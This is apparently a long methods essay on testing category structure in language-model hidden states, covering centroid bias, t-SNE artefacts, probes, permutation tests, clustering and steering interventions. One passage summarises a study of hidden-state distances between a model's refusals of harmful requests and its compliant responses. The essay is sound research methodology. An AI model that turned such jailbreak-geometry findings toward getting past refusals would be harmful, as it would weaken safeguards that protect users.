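Comparing each prompt's distance to its own category's centroid with its distances to the other centroids can be just as misleading. Suppose 120 vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, are divided at random into four "categories" of 30. Each vector contributes a thirtieth of its own centroid, which moves that centroid closer to it. A vector is typically 62.9 from its own centroid and 65.1 from any other. This gap is small but varies so little between vectors that practically all 120 will be closest to their own centroid, even though the labels are meaningless. To avoid this, the researcher should exclude a prompt and all its paraphrases from the centroid it is compared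 with.

### How far apart centroids fall by chance

Suppose a researcher has 20 algebra prompts and 20 geometry prompts whose encodings come from the same distribution, again with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 independent coordinates. Each coordinate of a centroid is an average of 20 numbers, so its variance is 1/20. The difference between the two centroids therefore has a variance of 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1 in each coordinate, and the expected squared distance between them is 4,096 × 0.1 = 409.6. The centroids will be about 20 units apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, even though the true distance is zero.

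In general, sampling error alone gives an expected squared gap of

tr(S)(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>)

where S is the covariance matrix of the encodings within a category and tr(S), its trace, is the sum of the coordinates' variances. If the categories have different covariances, the expression becomes tr(S<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + tr(S<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub>. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) explains that the extra distance comes from noise at right angles to the true gap. In thousands of dimensions there are thousands of such directions, so the noise easily hides the gap. A true gap of 5 units would raise the typical observed gap only from 20.2 to 20.8.

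The error also depends on category size, which can create a false pattern. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that noise inflates some distances more than others when conditions are not equally noisy. Suppose one category has 60 prompts and three others have 20 each, all from the same distribution. The large category will look central only because its average is more precise. Its centroid will be about 5.8 units from the common mean, while the others will be about 13.1 units away.

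### The corrected estimate and a split-half check

Subtracting the expected error from the observed squared gap gives an estimate that is right on average:

|c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>2</sub>|² − tr(S<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> − tr(S<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub>

Here c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the observed centroids, and the researcher estimates S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> from the encodings. This gives the same result as the earlier estimate from the distance matrix, which subtracts the average squared distance within categories from the average squared distance between them (leaving out the zeros on the diagonal). The estimate can be negative, and will be about half the time if the true centroids coincide.

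Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, built a test on this quantity. The classical test for equal averages, Hotelling's T², needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are more dimensions than data points. Chen and Qin's test only needs the estimate's standard error, which, if the true centroids coincide, is the square root of

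2 tr(S<sub>1</sub>²)/(n<sub>1</sub>(n<sub>1</sub> − 1)) + 2 tr(S<sub>2</sub>²)/(n<sub>2</sub>(n<sub>2</sub> − 1)) + 4 tr(S<sub>1</sub>S<sub>2</sub>)/(n<sub>1</sub>n<sub>2</sub>)

They also give less biased ways to estimate these traces than squaring the sample covariances. In the example with 20 prompts per category, the standard error is about 9.2. A true gap of 5 units gives an average estimate of 25, or 2.7 standard errors, so the test would usually detect a difference that barely shows in the raw gap.

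Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that the centroids coincide. An estimated squared gap of 3, with a standard error of 9.2, is compatible with a true squared gap of 20, which puts the centroids about 4.5 units apart. That is small compared with the typical distance of 90.5 units between prompts, but someone who knew the direction of the gap could sort prompts with 99% accuracy. A researcher who wants to claim a shared centre should therefore decide in advance how small a gap counts as none, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

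Chen and Qin's significance levels assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which requires that the variance not be concentrated in a few directions. Some language models are far from meeting this condition. In two models, Holmström and colleagues found 98% of the variance in two directions. The estimate is still right on average in such cases, but the researcher should get the significance level by shuffling the labels instead.

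In these formulas, n is the number of independent problems. The crossed design therefore requires averaging the three versions of each problem first, which leaves ten vectors per category. Every category uses the same templates, so any fixed effect of a template is the same in all the centroids and cancels when one centroid is subtracted from another.

A split-half check needs no formula for the error. The researcher randomly divides each category's problems into two halves, computes the algebra centroid minus the geometry centroid in each half, and takes the inner product of the two differences:

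(a<sub>1</sub> − g<sub>1</sub>) · (a<sub>2</sub> − g<sub>2</sub>)

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they contribute nothing on average, and the expected value is the true squared gap between the centroids. If the centroids coincide, the two differences point in unrelated directions and their product scatters around zero. A single split is noisier than the corrected estimate, but averaging over all possible splits gives exactly the corrected estimate.

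In *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, Caplette and Lippé (2026) compared several versions of this idea on brain recordings and simulated data. For squared Euclidean distance, subtracting the within-category average was usually the most accurate version in their simulations. They note that similar corrections can't fully remove the bias from correlation distance (cosine distance after subtracting each vector's average coordinate). Squared Euclidean distance is therefore the safer choice for testing whether centroids coincide.

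### Groups with the same centre

Categories can share a centroid without overlapping. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, by Wattenberg and colleagues, includes an experiment with two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, both drawn from distributions centred on the origin, with one group 50 times as tightly packed as the other. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.02, points in the wide group lie about 7 units from the centre and points in the tight group about 0.14, so distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly.

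At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly showed the tight group inside the wide one but made the tight group look much too large. At a perplexity of 50, the wide group became a ring around the tight group, because the wide group's points were all about the same distance from the tight group. Someone who saw only this map could easily conclude that the wide group was a ring.

Categories of prompts could differ in spread if, for example, one contained near-identical exercises and another contained varied ones. A test of the centroids should therefore come with a comparison of spread, such as the average squared distance within each category.

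### Why the middle of the map has no meaning

The centre of every t-SNE map is fixed in advance. In the gradient, the force that point j exerts on point i is equal and opposite to the force of i on j, because swapping i and j changes only the sign of y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>. The forces within each pair cancel, so the sum over all points is zero and the average position never moves. Jeong and Wu (2024) prove this in *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* for an idealised version with infinitely small steps. Since the points start around the origin, the finished map is centred there too. Practical versions adjust the step sizes in ways that can cause a slight drift, and some subtract the average after every step to prevent it.

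A t-SNE map of noise has the same centre as a map of real encodings. The centre also can't show whether the encodings share a large mean, because adding the same vector to every encoding leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged. t-SNE therefore produces the same map whether that vector has length 0 or 1,000.

### One point at the mean

Adding the common mean to the encodings before running t-SNE, to see where it falls on the map, can make the clusters disappear. Bergam and colleagues showed this with 400 points drawn from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear clusters, but they disappeared when a single point was added at the mean of the 400. A plot of the principal components hardly changed, apart from a new point in the middle. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

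This follows from the centroid identity, by which the mean is about 0.71 times as far from a typical point as the other points are. In 2,000 dimensions those other distances are nearly equal, so the mean becomes almost every point's nearest neighbour. For a single cloud of 400 points with independent coordinates, at a perplexity of 30, about 54% of each point's affinity would go to the added mean, and the rest would be divided among the 399 other points. Points from both clouds are then pulled towards the same place, and the affinities within each cloud are much weaker.

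The common mean can be closer to a typical prompt than another prompt of the same category is, even when the two categories are quite far apart. Let W be the average squared distance between prompts within each of two equal categories, and G the squared distance between their centroids. The average squared distance from a prompt to the common mean is about W/2 + G/4, which is less than W whenever G is less than 2W. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, W is 8,192, so the common mean is closer until the centroids are 128 units apart.

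Lower perplexities make the problem worse. Bergam and colleagues proved that at a perplexity of 1, a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one whose points are all equally far apart can have exactly the same t-SNE solutions once each dataset's mean is added to it as a point. Adding a single point affected UMAP less, although adding several could change the shape of its clusters a lot.

The effect also appeared in real text, but only with many added points. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points, about 10% of the total, to encodings of 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, and the silhouette score of the map halved. They placed each point halfway between the average of ten random articles and one of two cluster centres, which were found without the topic labels. They chose these positions to link topics together, and did not place the points at the overall mean. The experiment therefore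 shows that averages can blur real categories, but not that a single centroid would noticeably damage a map of news articles.

### Adding centroids after the map

The safest rule is to run t-SNE on the prompts alone and add any centroids afterwards, including category centroids. A category centroid would be unusually close to every prompt in its category, so including it in the run would tend to pull those prompts together and make the clusters look tighter.

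There are several ways to mark a centroid on a finished map:

- Average the map positions of the category's prompts. This is fine for placing a label, but it is not where t-SNE would put the centroid, and if the category has split into two islands, the mark may land in the empty space between them.
- Mark the prompt whose encoding is closest to the category's centroid. This is usually the best choice, since the mark shows a real encoding that t-SNE has already placed.
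- Hold every prompt fixed and find the position that minimises the loss for the centroid, as Liu and colleagues did for new points. The openTSNE package has a function for adding points to a finished map. The researcher should place each centroid separately so that the centroids don't affect each other. A common mean that lies between two clusters may still jump to the edge of one of them.

None of these makes distances between centroids readable. A plot of the first two principal components is better for that. The projection is linear, so each projected centroid is exactly the average of its projected prompts, and adding it does not move the other points. The plot may omit the directions in which the centroids differ, so it needs a table of the corrected squared gaps beside it.

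### Do prompts converge on concept attractors?

Convergence through the layers is the most ambitious of the three meanings. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, propose that a model's layers draw prompts about the same concept towards a region they call an attractor. Their first example is a t-SNE map of 28 prompts, seven each about *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter, in which Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states form a cluster for each fictional world. They also show cosine similarity matrices for questions about invented authors, 20 per author, in which the blocks for each author become clearer at layer 24.

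The paper estimates an attractor by averaging the hidden states of all the prompts about a concept at one layer, so the attractor is a category centroid. The paper doesn't specify how it reduces a prompt's tokens to one hidden state. It uses the layer that maximises the separation between concepts, which makes the groups look clearer than they would at a layer fixed in advance. This was layer 24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages.

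Their explanation is that the layers act as a contraction. A function f is a contraction if there is a number k below 1 such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y|

for every x and y. Applying a contraction repeatedly brings every starting point to the same fixed point. If the layers together formed one contraction for all inputs, Narnia and *Star Wars* prompts would also converge on each other, so Chytas and Singh propose a separate attractor for each concept. If they are right, the categories do not share a centre.

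To support this, they fit a separate contraction to each concept and plot the results for four concepts. Each contraction has the form Mx + t, where M is a matrix and t is a vector, and applying it several times should carry the concept's layer 0 states to its layer 24 states. The fit is weak evidence because a trivial contraction always exists. If M is zero and t is the concept's centroid, the map sends every prompt straight to the centroid, with an error equal to the spread around it. To be convincing, the fitted map would need a lower error than this trivial one on prompts left out of the fit.

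### What shrinking distances leave open

Chytas and Singh's main numerical criterion is that the average distance between a concept's prompts is much smaller at some layer than at layer 0. A smaller distance alone would not establish a contraction, partly because the scale of hidden states changes with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that their norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers analysed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude from the input embeddings to the final layers as common. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) also found that activations grow in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the attractor study.

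Suppose two hidden states of length 50 are 10 units apart, and later have length 400 and are 20 units apart. They have moved apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance has fallen from 0.02 to 0.00125. Cosine distance ignores the growth in length, but it also falls for every pair of prompts, related or not, if the mean they all share grows faster than the differences between them. To support the claim of a common centre, the researcher has to show that distances within a concept shrink relative to distances between concepts.

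Layer 0 is also an odd starting point. Jaca and colleagues note that hidden states near the input are close to the raw token embeddings, so different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors and repeated tokens have identical ones. With last-token pooling, two prompts that end in different words would start far apart whatever they mean. Almost any later processing that mixes in context could then bring them closer.

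In a similar study, growth in scale could be mistaken for convergence. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, subtract the average distance within a category from the average distance between that category and everything else. They report that this index peaks in the middle-to-late layers of three models, and interpret the peak as convergence. But if every vector becomes four times as long, the index also becomes four times as large, even though the arrangement hasn't changed. The index also rises if categories move apart while their members stay equally spread out. Their control with shuffled labels doesn't rule out either explanation, because the shuffled index would be near zero at any scale. Dividing the two distances instead of subtracting them would remove the effect of scale.

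A direct test of contraction has to change a hidden state and follow the change. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) defines a suitable function, which varies the last token's state before the next block and holds all other tokens' states fixed. A researcher can then measure whether two nearby inputs to that block produce outputs that are closer together, relative to their length. Comparing different prompts at a given depth doesn't test this. *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026), which fits contraction rates to representations from different depths, similarly cautions that its estimates do not describe the action of any single layer.

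In a related test, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B with points from a grid in two principal components and found attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. However, they used a single prompt, and the proposed concept attractors are mostly in the upper half of the model.

### What the interventions add

Chytas and Singh also used their centroids to change what models do, which is better evidence than any map that the centroids contain useful information. Subtracting the average hidden state of toxic sentences at layer 16 reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, although the output's overlap with the reference text also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3. Adding the average for a programming language led the model to rewrite code in that language without being asked. Adding an image-derived vector at every step reduced invented details in image descriptions, and perturbing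 the average for an example produced more useful synthetic training data. In another test, they blocked answers too similar to an author's centroid. This removed most of the text the model was supposed to forget and lowered general ability by at most 1.5 points, but it requires only that the centroid can identify the author.

Adding a vector can change a model's output whether or not the layers contract nearby states towards it. Chytas and Singh compared their method with other ways of controlling a model, but not with random vectors of the same length. Their vectors also include the common mean, so subtracting the "toxicity" average removes much of what all sentences share. Subtracting the difference between the toxic and neutral averages would isolate toxicity better, but they chose not to require neutral examples.

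One of Chytas and Singh's own results gives reason to be cautious about centroids. For simple arithmetic tasks such as subtracting 2, the hidden states formed separate clusters for two-digit and three-digit examples. Adding the average hidden state over all the examples made the model subtract 2 correctly from 19% of three-digit numbers. The average over three-digit examples alone worked for 43%, and the average over two-digit examples worked for 27%. Across six such comparisons, the average over examples of the wrong length did better than the overall average five times and tied once. They suggest that averaging over several clusters can give a point that doesn't correspond to any attractor.

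## Testing category structure without the map

A researcher can test claims about categories directly on the encodings, without making a map. The tests below are ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest. Probes test whether encodings predict the category, neighbour agreement tests whether prompts of one category are close together, and clustering without labels tests whether the categories form separate groups. Only an intervention, in which the researcher alters hidden states and records what the model then does, can test whether the model uses the category.

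### Probes

To test whether encodings predict the category (claim 1), the researcher trains a probe on some prompts and measures its accuracy on others. Accuracy on the training prompts isn't evidence for the claim when the encodings have more dimensions than there are prompts, because a linear probe can then fit almost any labels. With 120 encodings of 4,096 numbers each, the probe would normally reach 100% training accuracy even on labels chosen by coin flips.

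The test prompts should differ from the training prompts in both problem and template. In the crossed design with 120 prompts, the researcher can hold out two problems from each category and one of the three templates. The probe trains on the other 32 problems in the other two templates (64 prompts), and the test uses the eight held-out problems in the held-out template. Rotating through five sets of problems and three templates takes 15 probes and tests every prompt once.

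Control labels show how well the same procedure performs when the labels have no meaning. The simplest control gives each problem a random label, shared by all its versions. Accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over many random labellings, should then be at chance. If it is higher, the test set probably contains near-duplicates of training problems.

A harder control uses arbitrary groups of real topics. Suppose algebra and geometry each consist of four topics, such as quadratics or circles. There are 35 ways to divide the eight topics into two groups of four, and only one separates algebra from geometry. If each topic has its own distinct centroid, a linear probe can learn to recognise each topic and do well on all 35 divisions. High accuracy on the real division is then no evidence that the model represents algebra as a category. A better test is to hold out whole topics, because a probe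 trained on three topics from each side should classify the remaining two correctly only by chance unless the topics within a category have something in common.

Even if a probe is perfectly accurate on held-out prompts, the encodings may not form clusters. Suppose one direction in the encodings tracks difficulty, and the problems are spread evenly along it from 0 to 10. If the researcher labels everything above 5 as "hard", a probe can predict the label almost perfectly, although there is no gap at 5, and it would do just as well with a boundary at 3. Encodings with thousands of dimensions can contain many such directions, so probes often succeed where there are no clusters.

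### Neighbour agreement

Neighbour agreement measures whether prompts are close to others of the same category. For each prompt, the researcher finds the k nearest other prompts in the original space and calculates the fraction that share its category, then averages this fraction over all prompts. With five categories of 40 prompts, each prompt has 199 possible neighbours, 39 of them from its own category, so chance agreement is 39/199, or about 20%. Unequal category sizes raise the chance level, which is 62% with 90 algebra prompts and 30 geometry prompts.

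Including several versions of the same problem can make agreement look high even when category has no effect. In the crossed design, chance agreement is 29/119, or 24%. At k = 5, if a prompt's two nearest neighbours are always the other versions of its own problem and the other three are random, agreement is 54%. The researcher should therefore exclude other versions of the same problem when looking for neighbours, which makes chance agreement 27/117, or 23%.

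Neighbour agreement depends only on the order of the distances, so it can be high even when the categories are not far apart. Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets, made by adding a constant to every squared distance, have exactly the same neighbour agreement as the originals. A probe can also succeed when agreement is low. In the earlier example with two categories that differ in one of 1,000 coordinates, the best possible guess is right 84% of the time, but with 100 prompts per category, neighbour agreement at k = 10 would be only about 3 percentage points above chance.

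Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose a weighted version that uses t-SNE's own affinities. Their precision score is the share of a point's total affinity that goes to points with the same label. A researcher can compute it before making a map. If precision is low at that stage, missing clusters are due to either the perplexity or a mismatch between the labels and the data, not the layout step.

In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2025) used neighbour agreement to follow a small model as it learned 50 invented tasks. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model had to recognise each task from an instruction made of arbitrary symbols. For each prompt with a new instruction, they found the ten nearest training prompts in the original space. The share with the same task rose sharply during training. This is good evidence of grouping by task, at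 least in this artificial setting, because the training data also included instructions that differed by one word but belonged to different tasks.

Distances to neighbours can be misleading when groups differ in size. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, compared a small Llama model's refusals of harmful requests with its compliant responses. Each encoding was the average hidden state of a response's first eight tokens, and the distance to a group was the average distance to the five nearest training examples in it. Refusals were 1.33 from other refusals on average. Compliant responses were 2.98 from other compliant responses and 2.91 from refusals, so by this measure they had no region of their own. But the training set had 526 refusals and only 33 compliant responses, and a larger group is more likely to contain a close neighbour by chance.

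When responses were scored by the difference between the two distances, a random compliant response still scored higher than a random refusal 96% of the time. But as a yes-or-no classifier, the method was right 88% of the time, which is worse than calling every response a refusal. That would have been right for 226 of the 240 test cases, or 94%. Xu's figures imply that the classifier correctly identified 13 of the 14 compliant responses but mislabeled 27 refusals as compliant. Refusals also tend to open with stock phrases, so the first eight tokens might separate the groups by wording alone.

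### Permutation tests

A researcher who finds 29% agreement where chance is 20% needs to know how often random labels would do as well. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the category labels many times and recalculating the score each time. If b of m shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The same method works for average distances. The pairwise distances being averaged are not independent, because each prompt contributes to many of them. A set of n encodings has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, so 200 prompts have 19,900, and one unusually long prompt can increase 199 of them.

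Shuffling the labels of pairs ("same category" or "different category") doesn't solve this. It treats the distances as independent, and it creates impossible patterns in which A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C. Suppose a researcher tests whether 40 algebra prompts are closer to each other than to 160 other prompts. Suppose also that category has no effect, but each prompt adds its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to all its distances. The difference between the two average distances then has a standard deviation of 0.18. Shuffling the pairs gives a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a chance difference of 0.18 would get a p-value of about 0.001. Shuffling the prompts' labels gives the right spread because each prompt keeps its own distances.

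All versions of a problem must share one shuffled label, so the number of problems limits how strong the evidence can be. With three algebra problems and three geometry problems, there are only ten ways to split the six into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, even with hundreds of paraphrases.

The earlier correction for trying many layers compares the best real score with the highest score from each shuffle. Each shuffle has to use the same shuffled labels at every layer, because neighbouring layers have similar encodings and their chance scores rise and fall together. If chance scores vary more at some layers than at others, the researcher should first rescale each layer's scores using the mean and standard deviation of that layer's shuffled scores. Otherwise, most of the highest scores will come from the noisiest layers. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides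 the threshold by the number of layers, which for 32 layers gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. It is stricter than necessary for layers this similar, and reaching that threshold takes at least 639 shuffles.

A small p-value doesn't rule out a confound such as the source of the prompts. If each source covers several categories, the researcher can control for differences between sources by shuffling labels only among prompts from the same source.

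### Clustering without labels

To test the second part of claim 3, that the groups match the categories, the researcher runs a clustering algorithm without giving it the categories, then compares its clusters with the categories.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures the match by counting pairs. Let a be the number of pairs that are together in both the clusters and the categories, b the number that are apart in both, N the number of all pairs, and E the value of a + b expected by chance for groups of the same sizes. Then

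ARI = (a + b − E) / (N − E)

A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

For example, suppose an algorithm puts three algebra prompts and one geometry prompt in one cluster and two geometry prompts in another. Of the 15 pairs, 4 are together in both groupings and 6 are apart in both, so the groupings agree on 10 pairs, or 67%. The clusters contain 7 pairs and the categories contain 6, so by chance 7 × 6/15 = 2.8 pairs would be together in both and 4.8 would be apart in both. This makes E 7.6, and the ARI, after correcting for chance, is 2.4/7.4, or 0.32.

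The ARI can't show that the groups are separate, because algorithms such as k-means divide any data into as many clusters as the user requests. Even a single smooth cloud with algebra mostly on one side would give a positive ARI. To test for separation, the researcher needs a model of how the data would look without clusters, such as the matched noise from the t-SNE protocol. The researcher runs the clustering algorithm on the encodings and on, say, 999 sets of noise, and compares the silhouette scores. Each problem should appear only once, or families of paraphrases will count as clusters. If the encodings score higher than the noise, they are not a single bell-shaped cloud, but an uneven cloud with long tails might also score higher. A histogram of prompts left out of the clustering, plotted along the line between two cluster centres, helps to show whether there is a real gap.

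Some algorithms include this kind of check. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) estimated the density of encodings around each point and treated density peaks as clusters. They merged two peaks unless the dip between them was deeper than sampling noise would explain. They used last-token encodings of 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

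In Llama 3 8B, the ARI between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27 when prompts contained only the question. With five solved examples before the question, the ARI reached 0.82 in an early layer. In that layer, 75 of the 77 clusters had more than 80% of their members from a single subject. After the middle of the network, only 10 to 20 clusters remained.

Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help the model identify the subject earlier and more accurately, but shared text could also explain the result. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so if each question was given examples from its own subject, all prompts on that subject contained the same five examples. The score without examples is therefore the safer estimate of how strongly the model groups questions by subject. A fair test of the effect of examples would give prompts on the same subject different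 examples.

The study also shows that a model can use a property without forming clusters by it. To answer a question, the model has to output A, B, C or D. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B with five examples, the ARI between clusters and answer letters was below 0.05, yet the model got 65% of the questions right. A fine-tuned version had the same accuracy, although its encodings clustered more by answer letter, with an ARI that reached about 0.25.

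### Why testing clusters from the map is circular

Researchers sometimes find clusters on a t-SNE map and then test whether the clusters differ in the original encodings. The clusters will almost always differ, even in noise, because t-SNE groups points that are already close in those encodings.

The problem appears even in one dimension. If 120 numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 are split at their average, the two halves have means about 1.6 apart and standard deviations of only 0.6. A t-test comparing them would give a t-value of about 14, which looks like overwhelming evidence for two groups although there is only one. Training a probe to predict the cluster is just as circular, since the probe only has to learn where the split was.

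Using new prompts doesn't help if the researcher assigns each one to its nearest cluster and then tests the same distances, because the assignment itself makes the groups differ. The researcher can instead run the whole procedure, including the map and the clustering, on matched noise and check whether the real clusters are further apart than the noise clusters. Another sound test uses information not used in the clustering, such as categories chosen in advance.

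Outside categories can still influence the result if they are used to choose the settings. Wu and Varshney tested five existing language models on 16 word tasks in three categories: translation, grammar and general knowledge. They gave k-means the true number of groups, applied t-SNE first if it improved the clustering, and reported only the layer that best matched the categories. The ARI for category ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. These are best-case scores because all three choices favour a good match. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how much of the score these choices alone can produce.

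Another problem with that experiment is that each category used different kinds of input word, and each encoding came from the last token of that word. For example, knowledge prompts ended in names of places or people, while grammar prompts ended in ordinary English nouns, verbs and adjectives. The encodings could therefore form these groups based on the final word, even if they did not encode the task. The experiment with invented tasks is better evidence because its tasks used the same inputs.

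### From a map to steering

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, used a t-SNE map, then probes, and then interventions, which claim 6 requires. They had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker. On the map, the states for different steps became more separate in deeper layers.

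Probes recognised the state before step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, but that state usually comes from the end of the prompt template, which is the same for every problem. Step 5 is more informative, because accuracy started at 58–77% and passed 90% only after layer 6. When the instruction-trained version answered without a required format, probes trained on the numbered answers still scored 83–93% at their best layers. They did about as well on answers without "Step" markers, so the markers can't fully explain the accuracy.

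Probes with shuffled step labels averaged 59%, but always answering "not this step" may be a higher baseline. Each probe separates one step from all the others, so with about five steps per answer, that reply would be right roughly 80% of the time if the test data kept the natural proportions. The shuffled probes don't reflect this baseline because their training weighted both classes equally, which discourages always giving that reply. Some of the results on free-form answers may therefore be less impressive than they look. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, would have avoided the problem.

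Sun and colleagues also predicted whether the final answer would be correct. A predictor using features from the late steps scored 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.65 for one using only the number of steps. Balancing the data for length barely changed the 0.85 score. A predictor trained on one set of problems did much worse in other settings, scoring 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.60 on free-form answers to the original problems.

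For the interventions, they calculated the average difference between the state before the final answer and the states before the steps. Taking the difference within each problem removes whatever that problem's states have in common. Adding this vector during generation shortened the model's reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened it. At low strengths, accuracy changed by only about 1%, but at high strengths the model got stuck in loops. The smooth change in reasoning length, both when adding and when subtracting the vector, is good evidence that this direction affects when the model stops.

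A second intervention pulled the model back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever it strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, with almost no change on shorter ones. These percentages fit 13 extra correct answers out of 171 and 5 out of 65, so the gains rest on few problems. The study doesn't compare either intervention with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the particular direction.

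### Injecting better representations

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, did include such controls. They studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the disguised ones, which replace "pick up" with "attack" and similarly rename everything else. The researchers made 15 sets of disguised names. As the model reasoned, its hidden states for the same action under different names became more alike, and from about layer 20 they formed clusters by action.

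To test whether these states help, the researchers averaged each action's hidden states from late in successful solutions and subtracted the average over all actions to remove what all actions share. On 100 new puzzles, they mixed the result into that action's hidden states early in the model's reasoning and rescaled each state to its original length. For comparison, they injected random vectors of the same length.

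In early layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, possibly because they weakened the misleading meanings of the disguised names. Without random vectors as a control, the researchers could have credited this gain to the action vectors. From layer 20 onwards, the action vectors did clearly better than random ones, and vectors averaged over all the sets of names did best.

The gains were mostly small. With the averaged vectors, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points from 33% for one set of names, but by only 1 point for two others. The mean gain over the 14 sets was 4 points. Each figure is the best of four layers, which makes the gains look larger than they would at a layer chosen in advance.

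Subtracting the correct action vectors also lowered accuracy, by 2.3 to 2.9 points more than subtracting vectors for the wrong actions, with margins of about 1 point. In another test, the researchers replaced the hidden states for the action names altogether. The model did better with the right action vectors than with shuffled ones, but it kept reasonable accuracy even when every action had the same vector. It evidently has other ways to track the actions, perhaps through the surrounding words.

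Two models can have similarly arranged hidden states without having similar abilities. When QwQ's base model, which has no reasoning training, read QwQ's reasoning, its hidden states converged in much the same way as QwQ's. Injecting vectors into the base model still brought no noticeable improvement, because it broke down on such long texts.

### Controls for an intervention

An intervention can change a model's answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the category. Each of these controls deals with one of them:

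| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| The vector for a different category | Any realistic change to the hidden states would have the same effect |
| Subtracting the common mean from the vector | The effect comes from what all prompts share |
| Problems that played no part in making the vector | The vector carries answers to particular problems |
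| Layer and strength chosen on separate problems | The researcher picked the most favourable of many results |
| Measurements of unrelated behaviour | The model has simply become worse, or more talkative |

Random vectors can be too weak a baseline. Hidden states often vary mainly in a few directions, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to all of them, so it may hardly affect later layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues found random vectors too weak for their subtraction test and used vectors for the wrong actions instead.

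Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, show why measuring several behaviours matters. They used k-means to divide the hidden states of Phi-4, another language model, into 50 clusters while it looked for short routes between cities. They interpreted the clusters from the text, made a vector for each of six that seemed meaningful, and injected the vectors one at a time. The vector for generating routes increased the number of routes by 144%, but all six vectors, including the one for giving a final answer, increased it by at least 35%. Each figure is the largest effect over six layers and several strengths. An increase alone is therefore weak evidence that a cluster has the role its label suggests. It is more convincing that, for each of the six behaviours measured, a vector with a relevant role produced the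 largest change.

For algebra and geometry, the researcher could use problems that either method can solve. Adding the vector from the algebra centroid to the geometry centroid should make geometric solutions more common, and should do so more than adding a vector of the same length between two other categories' centroids. Removing that direction should make the model's choice of method depend less on the type of problem. The removal test is important because adding the vector may work like adding the word "geometry" to the prompt, which could affect the model's choice even if it never uses that direction when it solves problems on its own.

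## A published claim checked step by step

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) combines mean pooling, a cosine distance matrix and t-SNE in a single argument. The paper is about YAR, an AI agent that stays consistent across sessions by loading a long document about its identity. Vasilenko asked whether this document puts a language model into a particular region of its activation space, regardless of the document's wording. The paper gives good evidence that paraphrases of the document have similar encodings. The evidence that identity documents are special is much weaker, and the paper does not show that the model's layers pull its hidden states towards a fixed point.

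### The experiment

YAR's document is 609 words long (1,631 tokens), mostly in Russian, and describes the agent's drives, reasoning, memory and commands. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases by hand, changing the sentences, section names and layout but keeping the content. Seven control documents of similar length and format describe other agents, such as a medical companion, a legal advisor and a fitness coach. The last text is a five-sentence summary of YAR's document.

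Each encoding is the average of a text's hidden states at layer 8, 16 or 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vasilenko compared the 28 distances among the eight YAR documents with the 56 distances between YAR documents and controls, then repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 9B.

| Model | Layer | Among YAR documents | YAR to controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 2.5 |
| Llama | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 2.7 |
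| Llama | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 3.2 |
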